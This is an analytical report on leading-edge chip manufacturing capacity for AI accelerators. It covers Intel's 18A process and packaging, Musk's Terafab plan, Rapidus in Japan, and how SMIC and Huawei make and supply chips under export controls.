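Intel's 18A process combines gate-all-around transistors with wiring that delivers power through the back of the chip. TSMC is introducing this kind of power delivery with its A16 process. Intel already makes laptop and server processors on 18A in volume, and in the second quarter of 2026 it made about 25% more than planned. It mainly offers outside customers an improved version, 18A-P, which entered risk production in June. At this stage, Intel makes small batches to prove the process before mass production.

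Tan announced on 18 November that Intel had "just signed the first customer" for 18A. Intel's technology chief later said the customer would use 18A-P, but the company did not name the customer or give the size of the order. Calling this customer the first is confusing, because Microsoft and Amazon had announced plans for 18A chips in 2024. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Japanese chip designer Socionext had also said in August that it would use 18A-P. Tan may have meant the first firm order for volume production. Reports have also linked Apple to 18A-P, but neither company has confirmed this.

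At the same event, Tan put the yield of 18A at 70%. Rojas (2026) noted in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* that Tan did not say which measure of yield he meant. The difference is very large for accelerators. If 70% of laptop processor dies measuring 115 mm² work, the yield formula used earlier implies that only about 17% of 858 mm² dies would work on the same process. A wafer would then provide about ten good dies of the larger size, compared with 36 at a 60% yield.

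A customer could raise the 17% yield by using several smaller dies or adding spare circuits. AI companies might accept 17% for a while, because each good die from a $20,000 wafer would cost $2,000, which is affordable in a product that sells for $30,000. But the foundry would need more than three times as many wafers to deliver the same number of accelerators. The same caution applies to Samsung's reported yields, because they come from a process that it first used for phone chips.

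Intel's next process, 14A, is its main hope of winning large customers. In July 2026 the company removed the threat of cancellation by committing to volume production in 2028, partly because its own products need the capacity. Risk production, also for Intel's own products, should start in the second half of 2027. Intel sent customers a nearly final design kit in October.

Outside interest is broad but not yet firm. In September TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm are all reportedly* reported a claim by the investment bank Piper Sandler that all eight companies were evaluating Intel's 14A process. Evaluating a process costs much less than designing a chip for it. In its *1Q2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Intel had said to expect early commitments between the second half of 2026 and the first half of 2027. Blackwood noted that Intel named no new high-volume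 customer in its October results, although it has licensed technology to Terafab, Musk's planned chip factory. A company that committed in early 2027 and needed two to three years to design its chip would receive it in 2029 or 2030.

Intel also needs capacity for its own chips, and its immediate priority is to make more server processors. It plans to spend over $20 billion on fabs and equipment in 2026, about a third of TSMC's budget. Intel expects weak PC sales until at least mid-2027, which could free 18A wafers for other uses.

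### Packaging as an easier way in

A customer can use Intel's packaging without moving its processor to an Intel process. TSMC makes the dies, and Intel joins them to the HBM. The designer still has to change the chip's connections and the package around it, but can keep most of the physical layout.

EMIB also uses less silicon than a full interposer, because Intel sets small silicon bridges into the base of the package only where two dies need dense wiring between them. If a package needed 12 bridges of 50 mm² each, one wafer would supply enough bridges for about 110 packages. TSMC gets only about 16 of its large CoWoS-L interposers from a wafer. But EMIB needs a more complicated base, and those bases are scarce too.

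EMIB-T, a newer version, adds vertical connections through the bridges, which helps deliver power to large AI chips. Intel reported in July that its order backlog was growing and that customers would start volume production in 2027. In November Microsoft became the first company to announce that it would use EMIB for its own Azure chips. Rojas reported that the two companies gave no production date and did not say whether the chip was an accelerator.

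EMIB could also help TSMC's Arizona fabs. Intel has a packaging plant in New Mexico, while Amkor's Arizona campus was not due to start production until 2028. TSMC's 3 nm customers in Arizona could use Intel's plant to package their accelerators without sending the dies to Taiwan.

### How much capacity they could add by 2028

| Late 2026 | TSMC | Samsung | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest process in volume production | N2 | SF2 | 18A |
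| Estimated transistors per mm² | 313 million | 231 million | 238 million |
| Yield | not published | 50–60% in 2025 press reports | 70%, measure not stated |
| Foundry revenue, second quarter | $40.2 billion in total | about $3.2 billion | $0.3 billion from outside customers |
| AI customers | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and others | Tesla and Groq; Anthropic unconfirmed | Microsoft, for packaging |

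The density figures are estimates TechInsights published in early 2025 for the densest circuits each process allows. By these estimates, Samsung and Intel fit about a quarter fewer transistors into the same area than TSMC does. Other features of a process also matter, and Intel's method of delivering power should help large chips. Both companies trail TSMC much further in customers than in technology.

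If TSMC makes an average of 130,000 wafers a month at 3 nm in 2028 and AI products take 86% of them, as in SemiAnalysis's model for 2027, TSMC will make about 1.3 million 3 nm wafers for AI that year. Anthropic's reported order from Samsung would add less than 1% to that total, even if Samsung made all 200,000 chips in 2028.

If Google or Meta also placed a large order, Samsung might use 10,000 wafers a month for data-centre accelerators, about 9% of TSMC's total. But if Samsung got only half as many good chips from each wafer as TSMC, it would add 4% to 5% to the supply of accelerators. Samsung's share would be even smaller if the total included TSMC's 2 nm and 5 nm wafers.

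Intel will probably add almost no accelerator wafers by 2028. The unnamed 18A-P customer could change that if its chip is an accelerator whose design is already well advanced, but 14A will come too late.

Intel could contribute more through packaging, which it expects to bring in billions of dollars a year soon. If each package sold for $1,000, $2 billion of sales would mean two million accelerators. At ten packages per wafer, TSMC's planned packaging capacity for 2028 would be enough for about 31 million. Intel would therefore add roughly 6%, provided there are enough processor dies and HBM to fill the packages.

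Intel's own server processors will ease the shortage indirectly. Most of Intel's competitors in this market use TSMC, so when an AI data centre buys processors made in Intel's fabs, TSMC has more leading-edge wafers left for accelerators.

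## Terafab, the chip factory planned by Tesla and SpaceX

Tesla and SpaceX, both led by Elon Musk, plan to make their own chips at Terafab, a site in Grimes County, Texas, northwest of Houston. The factory may use Intel's 14A process, though Intel would not run it. The two companies want processors for Tesla's cars and humanoid robots, and for data centres that SpaceX hopes to put in orbit. SpaceX absorbed Musk's AI developer, xAI, in February 2026, so Terafab would give a company that trains large AI models its own fab.

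### From Austin to Grimes County

Musk says he wants to build Terafab because suppliers cannot expand fast enough. In November 2025 he told Tesla's shareholders that even suppliers' best-case output would not meet the company's needs. In March 2026 he announced Terafab, which would start with an "advanced technology fab" in Austin that could make and test any kind of chip. Bloomberg's *Musk Says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI Chip Project to Kick Off in Texas* (2026) noted that he had no background in chipmaking and a history of over-promising.

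Intel joined the project on 7 April. Lip-Bu Tan said Intel would "help refactor silicon fab technology", which left the company's role unclear (McLaughlin, 2026, *Intel to Join SpaceX, xAI, and Tesla's Terafab Project in Texas*). Tesla broke ground on the Austin research fab the same month, according to Manufacturing Today's *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab*. SpaceX took on the first phase of the large factory. Musk told investors that the boards of Tesla and SpaceX both had to approve any deal between the two companies, according to remarks reproduced by the newsletter Semicon Alpha.

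SpaceX was much more cautious about Terafab in the prospectus for its share sale than Musk had been. It told investors that it had agreed only "a general framework" with Tesla, with no timetable or budget, and that Tesla and Intel could both leave. Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla's Terafab deal is far from done* (2026) concluded that Musk had rushed the announcement to help sell the shares. Lawyers list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, so the warnings alone are weak evidence against the project. The lack of any agreement on money or patents was more serious.

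In May, Manufacturing Dive (2026) reported that a county notice proposed a tax reduction for a plant beside the Gibbons Creek Reservoir. On 6 August, the state confirmed the site and offered a $30 million grant, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
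| March | $25 billion | the project as Musk first announced it | Electrek |
| May | $55 billion | "initial phases" | Manufacturing Dive |
| May | $119 billion | all phases, if SpaceX builds them | Manufacturing Dive |
| August | over $16.8 billion | first phase | Office of the Texas Governor |

News.at's *Musks Mega-Fabrik* (2026) noted that the companies had not explained in detail why the August figure was so much lower than May's $55 billion. State filings describe four phases, with construction from 2026 to 2036, so the $119 billion is a projection that depends on decisions years away.

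SpaceX can afford the first phase. Fortune (2026) put the company's capital spending at $18.4 billion in the second quarter, most of it on AI computing. If the whole first phase qualified for the federal tax credit at 35%, the credit would be worth about $5.9 billion, nearly 200 times the Texas grant.

Local support for the later phases may be harder to get. Democrats won the Texas governorship in November, and officials in another Texas county rejected a SpaceX request for property-tax relief that month, according to 鉅亨網's *#Terafab 新聞*, a Taiwanese news page.

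### Logic, memory and packaging on one site

Terafab would make processors and memory, then package and test them on the same campus. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* says it would supply only Musk's companies, which expect this arrangement to speed up production.

The time saved on each finished chip would probably be small, because a wafer spends three to four months in the fab and a flight from Taiwan takes less than a day. The benefit would be greater for the research fab, where engineers could change a design, make it, package it and find the fault without waiting for several companies. But processors and memory need different production lines even on one site, and a single power failure or storm could stop both.

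Musk also wants to change how fabs keep wafers clean. In January 2026 he bet that he would be able to eat a cheeseburger and smoke a cigar inside Tesla's fab, because sealed enclosures would protect the wafers. Existing fabs already move wafers in sealed pods, but they also keep the rooms clean because technicians have to open the machines for repairs.

Terafab's planned 100 million square feet (9.3 million m²) would make it more than five times the size of the world's largest building, according to Hong (2026). Most of that space cannot be ordinary cleanroom at the published price. Amkor's $12 billion packaging campus in Arizona is to have 93,000 m² of cleanroom. Terafab's total area would be 100 times as large for only ten times the money, and a fab costs more to equip than a packaging plant.

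### What a licence from Intel would transfer

In the spring, Musk said only that he planned to use 14A, and Tom's Hardware inferred the licence from his remarks. Jon Peddie Research later described Intel as licensing the process and helping to design the packaging, while Musk's companies run the plant.

A process licence normally includes the sequence of production steps, the materials and machine settings, the design kit and the right to use the patents. The owner of the process may also train the buyer's engineers or send its own. The buyer avoids years of research, and its chip designers can start work before the fab exists.

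The licence does not include a workforce that can run the process well. Two machines of the same model behave slightly differently, and engineers have to run thousands of wafers to learn which small change in pressure or temperature is ruining dies. Intel found that moving a process between its own fabs could lower yields, so it adopted a policy called Copy Exactly, under which each new fab reproduces the original in minute detail. Musk wants to redesign the fab, which conflicts with that approach.

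Past licences worked best when the buyer already had experienced people. GlobalFoundries licensed Samsung's 14 nm process in 2014 and was making chips in volume about two years later, but it already had a running fab and a large engineering staff. In 1976 a Taiwanese research institute licensed a process from the American company RCA and sent dozens of engineers there to train. Its pilot fab soon had better yields than RCA's, though the technology was well behind the leading edge.

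Terafab has begun hiring such people. Its director, Gary Jiang, spent nearly 18 years at Intel and managed one of its factories in Arizona (Zafar, 2026, *Musk's Terafab Scores 18 Year Intel Veteran As Foundry Manager*). Terafab will need thousands more and will compete for them with Intel, Samsung and TSMC.

Intel's licence also does not cover memory, because 14A is a process for making processors and Intel left the DRAM business in 1985. Terafab will have to get DRAM technology from another company or develop its own.

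### TSMC's condition

Musk has also been negotiating with TSMC, Intel's main rival, and confirmed the talks in early October (Shilov, 2026, *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration*). Days later, he denied that TSMC would take over the project and suggested that it could sublet cleanroom space, while Intel reaffirmed its own deal (Shilov, 2026, *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab*).

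On TSMC's October earnings call, C.C. Wei said the two sides were discussing whether TSMC could use Terafab's capacity. He said several arrangements were possible but that TSMC had to run the fab, 张 reported.

Wei did not explain the condition, but there are two likely reasons. TSMC would be exposing its methods, which are its main advantage, on a site where Intel is the technology partner. Poor yields under another company's management would also damage its reputation. TSMC does accept partners' money for fabs it runs itself, and three of its customers own 30% of its fab in Dresden.

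Musk may accept similar terms. Seyfferth (2026), in *Musk könnte TSMC laut Digitimes doch die Terafab betreiben lassen*, relayed a DIGITIMES report that TSMC could build and run Terafab after all. DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026) said only that Musk might reconsider control of Terafab.

Running the fab this way would probably produce working chips sooner. TSMC wants more space in the United States, and SpaceX has land and money. But the result would be another TSMC fab, built on SpaceX's land, so Musk would get more chips while still depending on TSMC.

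### Whether production can start in 2028

Tesla and SpaceX aim to reach volume production at Terafab by the third quarter of 2028 (Cherney, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla’s Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*), a schedule Musk called "very aggressive" (Reuters, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk*). They aim to produce test chips in 2027 (Alex, 2026, *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab*).

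It is unclear whether construction has begun. WOAI published *Elon Musk Breaks Ground on Massive Semiconductor Plant Northwest of Houston* (2026) on 13 August, but 鉅亨網 reported in a headline on 21 September that work had not yet started. Counting from August, SpaceX has about two years, which is the shortest building time in Wei's usual estimate, and full output would come later.

TSMC has been slower in America. It began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and started volume production about three and a half years later, in late 2024. At that pace, Terafab would start production in early 2030. At its second Arizona fab, TSMC expects at least 15 months between completing the building and starting volume production. If Terafab needed 15 months too, SpaceX would have to complete its first building by about spring 2027 to stay on schedule.

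Getting machines is another obstacle, because ASML expects to fall short of demand through 2028 and established customers have already placed orders. Tesla has ordered equipment for the research fab, and *Hanmi Semiconductor reportedly lands first back-end foothold at Terafab* (Li, 2026) reports an order for packaging machines. But in November the project was still trying to win over Japanese and Korean suppliers, some of whom doubted the schedule, according to *Musk's Terafab reportedly targets memory output on par with Samsung's DRAM capacity* (Hsiao, 2026).

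Intel's 14A process will be new, so Terafab would have to copy it while Intel was still changing it. Terafab would also have to reach volume production in 2028, the same year as Intel.

Newcomers have occasionally moved quickly. Samsung built its first modern DRAM fab in about six months in 1983 and 1984, using a chip design licensed from Micron, but then lost money for several years. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker founded in 2016, was producing DRAM by 2019, though, like Samsung, it started behind the leading edge.

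A less encouraging case is HSMC, a Chinese start-up that promised in 2017 to make 14 nm and 7 nm chips. Its founders had little chip experience but hired Shang-yi Chiang, who had led TSMC's research when it developed CoWoS. HSMC ran out of money and collapsed without producing any chips commercially. SpaceX has far more cash, but HSMC's failure shows that a few good hires don't guarantee success.

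Test chips in 2027 are possible because the Austin fab started earlier and Intel could make some of them. Volume production in 2028 is unlikely unless TSMC or Intel takes a much larger role in running the plant.

### How much Terafab would make

Musk's goal is to make enough computing hardware each year to use a terawatt of electricity. In August, News.at noted that SpaceX had given no target for wafers or processors. According to 鉅亨網, equipment suppliers later told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the target was a million wafers a month in 2032, with 700,000 for memory and 300,000 for processors. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* gives the date as after 2032 and compares the memory portion with Samsung's entire DRAM capacity.

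Terafab would make 12 million wafers a year, compared with TSMC's total capacity of about 17 million in 2024 across old and new processes. Its 300,000 processor wafers a month would be about three times TSMC's estimated 3 nm output in 2026.

The published budget would not pay for this. If a fab that makes 30,000 wafers a month costs $30 billion, the processor lines alone would cost about $300 billion. At that rate, the $16.8 billion first phase could make about 17,000 wafers a month if all the money went into processors. That would produce 3.7 million accelerators a year at 18 per wafer, or about a million if poor yields cut the number to five per wafer.

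Even the 2032 target would leave Musk far short of a terawatt. If each accelerator and its supporting chips use 2 kW, a terawatt would need 500 million accelerators a year. At 18 accelerators per wafer, that is about 2.3 million processor wafers a month, nearly eight times the target.

### Why supporters expect it to work

Supporters point to Musk's record of entering industries that experts thought were closed to newcomers. The SpaceX prospectus lists the first landing of an orbital rocket booster in 2015 and the first reuse in 2017, and by March 2026 one booster had flown 34 times. SpaceX also brings money to the project and customers for the chips. If SpaceX needs fewer chips than expected for its own plans, it can rent computing power to other AI developers, as it already does to Anthropic.

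SpaceX's experience with rockets may be a poor guide to making chips. It learned by launching, failing and trying again, but an engineer who changes an early step in a chip process may wait months for the result. Tesla's battery cells are a closer comparison, because making them also depends on high yields in a continuous process. In 2020 Tesla aimed to make 100 gigawatt-hours of its own cells a year by 2022, but at the end of 2022 it was making enough for about 1,000 cars a week, or roughly 4 gigawatt-hours a year. Its earlier Nevada plant grew much faster with Panasonic making the cells, an arrangement close to what Wei is asking for.

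### Sam Altman's plan for a network of fabs

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had tried to solve the same problem two years before Terafab. In February 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking $5 trillion to $7 trillion for chip factories, power and data centres. He discussed the plan with SoftBank, TSMC and investors in the United Arab Emirates. Altman later said he had never claimed to be raising $7 trillion.

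Altman wanted investors to pay for the fabs, existing chipmakers to operate them, and OpenAI to promise to buy chips. This would have given the fabs the experienced operators that Terafab lacks, but it required TSMC to accept Altman's forecast of demand. The New York Times reported that he had proposed 36 fabs and that TSMC executives mocked him as a "podcasting bro". Wei said publicly that Altman was too aggressive for him to believe.

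Reuters reported that by October 2024 OpenAI had dropped the plan for the time being because of the cost and time required. It turned to designing its own accelerator with Broadcom, which TSMC would manufacture, and in January 2025 it joined a $500 billion data-centre project called Stargate.

Altman's view of demand has proved sounder than his plan, judging by how much TSMC is now building. But a foundry that agreed in 2024 to build 36 fabs would have risked its survival on one start-up's forecast.

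### Should AI companies own fabs?

Like the buyer in the earlier investment model, an AI company with its own fab would have reason to build more capacity than TSMC does. Owning a fab would also protect the company from having to wait behind TSMC's other customers. SpaceX also hopes that chips designed and made in-house will perform better and cost less.

But a foundry can move capacity between customers when one needs less and another needs more. In the model, capacity for 142 wafers was enough in 92% of cases when demand averaged 100. If that demand were split equally among four companies whose needs varied independently, and each built a fab that met its own needs equally often, they would need capacity for 184 wafers in total, 30% more. The real saving from sharing is smaller, because AI companies' needs tend to rise and fall together.

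A fab owner also has to pay for each new chipmaking process or fall behind. AMD and IBM both had decades of manufacturing experience, but AMD spun off its fabs in 2009, creating GlobalFoundries, and IBM later paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its chip business. An AI company whose fab fell behind would have to run its models on worse chips than its competitors or leave an expensive factory idle.

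Securing supply through prepayments or guarantees to a foundry would be cheaper than building Terafab. According to its prospectus, SpaceX buys all its GPUs through individual purchase orders and has no long-term contracts with its direct chip suppliers. A foundry contract signed now would not produce wafers in 2027, but Terafab will produce only test wafers that year.

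## Rapidus in Japan and SMIC in China: foundries backed by states

Musk wants to license a chipmaking process for Terafab and learn to run it. Japan has been trying something similar since 2022, mostly with public money, through a new foundry called Rapidus. Rapidus can license foreign technology and buy EUV machines, but it has never made chips in volume. SMIC, China's largest foundry, has more than 20 years of experience and strong state support, but export controls stop it from buying EUV machines. Both companies are tests of whether state support can make up for such gaps.

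### How Rapidus got a 2 nm process

Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded Rapidus. Japan's share of the world chip market had fallen from about 50% in the 1980s to less than 10%, according to 半导体行业观察's *日本斥资1000亿，豪赌2nm* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters analysis.

The 2 nm process came from IBM, which still does chip research but has given up its fabs. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (2026) reports that Rapidus sent more than 150 engineers to IBM's research site in Albany, New York. About 80 of them later went to Chitose, Hokkaido, to set up the process in Rapidus's first fab. IBM had only made test chips with the process, so it could not teach Rapidus how to run it in volume.

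Rapidus built its fab quickly, breaking ground in September 2023 and making its first EUV exposure 19 months later. In July 2025 it produced a prototype with working transistors, but Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025) noted that the chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, did not disclose how many of the chips worked.

SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor, has been much harder to make. An advanced chip contains hundreds of millions of SRAM cells, so even very rare faults add up. On a chip with 300 million cells, a failure rate of one cell in a billion would leave about 74% of chips with no bad cells. At one in 100 million, only 5% would have none. Designers include spare cells to replace bad ones, but the spares soon run out if faults are common.

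Rapidus needed stable SRAM production by the summer of 2026 to stay on schedule. In November it still could not make usable SRAM and was at least months behind, according to people quoted in 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026).

### The delay to AI chips

On 3 December 2026 Rapidus postponed production of chips for AI data centres until the fiscal year ending in March 2029, or later. It still plans to start making standard 2 nm chips, for products such as cars and robots, between October 2027 and March 2028. Rapidus said potential customers were asking for more demanding specifications as AI advanced, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本“全村希望” Rapidus宣布推迟尖端芯片生产* (2026).

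That may be true, but the SRAM trouble suggests that the process is also late. Even the new date looks optimistic for AI chips. Faisal (2026), in *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*, cited a Nikkei report that customers would get the standard design kit as early as the start of 2027 and the high-performance kit around 2028. If they then need two to three years to design and test an accelerator, they will receive it in 2030 or 2031, though they could save some time by starting with a draft of the kit.

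### How much Japan is paying

Published totals for public money given to Rapidus range from ¥2 trillion to ¥2.9 trillion, mainly because they include different items. By April 2026 the Japanese government had approved ¥2.354 trillion in research support, about $15 billion, according to Arab News' *Japan approves additional $4 bln for chipmaker Rapidus* (2026). It has also bought ¥250 billion of shares, bringing the total to the ¥2.6 trillion reported in TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). Argus Media's *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026) lists about ¥300 billion more planned for the next fiscal year, as well as the private money that Rapidus still needs.

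| Source of money | Amount | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government research support | ¥2.354 trillion | approved |
| Government purchase of shares | ¥250 billion | paid |
| Further government subsidy | about ¥300 billion | planned for fiscal 2027 |
| Shares bought by 32 companies | ¥167.6 billion | raised in February 2026 |
| All private share purchases | about ¥1 trillion | target |
| Private loans | over ¥2 trillion | target |

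The 32 companies have supplied only about 6% of the money approved or invested so far. Rapidus needs roughly ¥5 trillion to reach stable 2 nm production and more than ¥7 trillion over the life of the project, so to finish it will need far more private money or another large contribution from taxpayers.

Japan has kept more control over Rapidus than the United States has over Intel. A "golden share" lets the government veto important decisions, such as technology partnerships. Most of the government's other shares carry no votes, but they convert into a controlling stake of about 60% if the company performs badly. These powers would let the government replace the managers or stop a sale, but they don't ensure that Rapidus can make its manufacturing process work.

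### Small orders, made quickly

Rapidus wants to compete on speed. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that the company aims to process a wafer in 50 days instead of the usual 120 or so, and an urgent order in 15.

In an ordinary fab, some machines clean or heat many wafers at once, so wafers may wait for a batch to fill. Rapidus plans to process every wafer individually, which would remove this wait and make small orders more practical. Engineers could also measure each wafer and adjust the settings for the next one. Rapidus expects AI models trained on these measurements to help it raise yields sooner.

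The time saved could help a customer while it is developing a chip. If a design needs three rounds of test wafers, one after another, cutting each round from 120 days to 50 brings the chip to market seven months earlier. Once volume production is under way, the customer receives wafers every week and cares less about how long each one took.

Tom's Hardware points out that single-wafer machines are complex and costly, and that some process fewer wafers than batch machines do. Speed also requires spare capacity. In a simple queueing model, a wafer's average wait is four times the processing time when a machine is busy 80% of the time, and 19 times when it is busy 95% of the time. Rapidus therefore has to leave some machines idle to deliver the speed it promises, but it has little room to do so, because Bajarin estimates that a fab loses money below 75 to 80% of capacity.

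### Why critics doubt it will pay

Rapidus plans to start at about 6,000 wafers a month and reach 25,000 within about a year. If it had to recover ¥5 trillion from five years of production at full capacity, each wafer would have to bring in about ¥3.3 million, or $21,000, on top of the cost of materials, electricity and staff. At half capacity the figure would be about $43,000. Public money means customers need not pay all of this, but taxpayers then won't get much of their money back.

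Small orders alone would not fill the fab. Rapidus would need 150 customers that each bought 2,000 wafers a year, and few customers of that size could afford a 2 nm design. International Business Strategies estimates that a design costs more than $700 million, which comes to more than $700 a chip when spread over 2,000 wafers with 500 working chips each.

By February 2026 Rapidus was talking to more than 60 companies and had quoted prices to about ten. Tom's Hardware found in July that none had committed to a large order. TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Launches Back-End Prototype Line* (2026) had mentioned an order from Canon for camera chips and said that Fujitsu and IBM Japan were likely to follow with orders for AI chips. Both accounts can be true if Canon's order is small. The government is paying up to ¥76 billion towards the Fujitsu and IBM Japan designs, so orders from those companies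 would be weak evidence that Rapidus can compete without subsidies.

An executive at one potential customer told Reuters that the company already used TSMC and could not move everything to Rapidus, because it might be unable to go back to TSMC if the project failed. Akira Minamikawa of the research firm Omdia was more hopeful. He expected TSMC to keep most of the market but thought the other 20% included many companies that TSMC gives low priority or that order too little to interest it. The shortage helps Rapidus, since customers have reportedly booked TSMC's 2 nm capacity into 2028 or 2029.

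Japan is also subsidising TSMC's fabs in Kumamoto, where TSMC plans to make 3 nm chips in 2028, so Japan will probably get leading-edge wafers from an experienced operator before Rapidus makes an AI chip in volume. If the aim is only to have chips made in Japan, TSMC is the safer choice. Rapidus would also give Japan a company that develops chipmaking processes at home and a nearby customer for Japanese makers of materials and machines. One Japanese official said it would take ten years to know whether Rapidus had succeeded.

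### What SMIC cannot buy

SMIC has working fabs, experienced engineers and many customers in China. State investors own part of it, and China's main state fund for the chip industry raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for its third round in 2024. Its difficulty is that American, Dutch and Japanese companies make most of the world's advanced chipmaking machines.

SMIC ordered an EUV machine in 2018, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, never let ASML deliver it. In December 2020 the United States restricted sales of American technology to SMIC, and in October 2022 it restricted sales of equipment for making advanced chips to all of China. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands did the same that September for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV. In December 2024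 the United States restricted more tools and banned sales of HBM to China.

ASML can still sell older DUV machines to China, as heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* explains. Chinese companies bought so many that the country accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024.

### How SMIC makes 7 nm chips without EUV

The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. A standard formula gives the closest spacing of lines that a machine can print in one exposure, measured from the centre of one line to the centre of the next:

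spacing ≈ 2 × k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and it is 1.35 for these machines. The factor k depends on the process, and 0.28 is about as low as manufacturers can go in practice. The result is 2 × 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 80 nm, but the finest wires on a 7 nm chip are only about 40 nm apart.

SMIC gets round the limit by turning each printed line into several. It first prints lines 80 nm apart and coats them with a thin film. It then etches the film off the flat surfaces, leaving it only on the two sides of each line, and removes the original lines. This leaves two thin lines for each original, spaced 40 nm apart. Repeating the process produces four lines for each original, spaced 20 nm apart. Notebookcheck calls this self-aligned quadruple patterning, and Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC uses it on the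 tightest layers of its newest process, N+3.

The method makes only parallel lines. SMIC needs further exposures to cut them into separate wires, and each cut has to be within a few nanometres of the right place. According to heise, some layers now need up to four exposures. An EUV machine could print many of these layers in a single exposure.

Every extra pass takes machine time and can introduce defects. Suppose a chip has 20 critical layers and each pass ruins 1% of the dies. With one pass per layer, 82% of the dies would survive, but with four passes only 45% would. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimated that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Huawei accelerator, compared with around three months at TSMC for similar nodes.

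Even so, N+3 is an achievement. SemiAnalysis took apart a Huawei phone processor made on it and found that the chip's circuits were about as dense as those of TSMC's N6, a 7 nm-class process that uses EUV. SMIC had not matched N6 on cost or maturity. TechInsights, quoted by Tom's Hardware, found N+3 well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes and expected "significant yield challenges".

SMIC can make somewhat denser chips with the same machines. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to be about 20% denser, but expects TSMC's best process to remain roughly twice as dense as SMIC's until 2030.

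### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Huawei, China's leading designer of accelerators, sells them under the name Ascend. Estimates of its 2025 output differ by a factor of four. The US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. SemiAnalysis projected 805,000, according to The Decoder, and Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. The higher figures include accelerators that Huawei built with stockpiled foreign memory and dies that TSMC had made for it.

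McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, compares a middle and a high case for Huawei's output with Nvidia's expected output. The table lists them with Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

| Estimate | Year | Huawei's accelerators | Nvidia's accelerators | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, middle case | 2025 | 400,000 | 4.5 million | under 3% |
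| McGuire, high case | 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 5% |
| McGuire, high case | 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | under 4% |
| McGuire, middle case | 2027 | 2 million | 10.1 million | 1% |
| McGuire, high case | 2027 | 4 million | 10.1 million | 2% |

Huawei's share of compute is much smaller than its share of chips because its chips are less powerful. Epoch AI estimates that the accelerators Huawei makes in 2026 average about 0.6 of an H100's computing power, while Nvidia's average 3.9. Huawei's output for the year would equal 880,000 H100s, about half the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Huawei would be far behind Nvidia even with 6% of compute, the top of Epoch AI's range.

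These figures compare specifications, and the gap in actual use is probably wider because Nvidia's more mature software keeps its chips busier. But Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, which matters a lot for inference. It also links many more chips into one system, up to 8,192 in its newest design, although traffic between distant chips shares the same connections and can slow the system down.

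### Memory is the tighter limit

SMIC has enough wafer capacity for far more accelerators than Huawei makes. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of that year to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 mm² each, and a wafer holds about 143 such dies. Even at a yield of 30%, Huawei could build 1.5 million Ascend 950s a year with fewer than 6,000 wafers a month, less than a tenth of SMIC's estimated capacity for 2026.

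Huawei does not have enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the American ban took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Of the 1.5 million accelerators in Epoch AI's estimate for that year, only 240,000 contain Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory that is easier to obtain, and the rest use stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

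SemiAnalysis expects the Chinese memory maker CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. But in Epoch AI's model this does little to close the gap in compute between Huawei and Nvidia. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and would get 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte, so it would produce nearly 200 times as much compute. By 2028 Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM, but its newer chips would get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, so it would still produce about 100 times as much compute.

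Smuggling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would help Huawei only to a limited extent. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12 to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output.

### A Chinese EUV machine

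In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. It produced EUV light but had not yet made any working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

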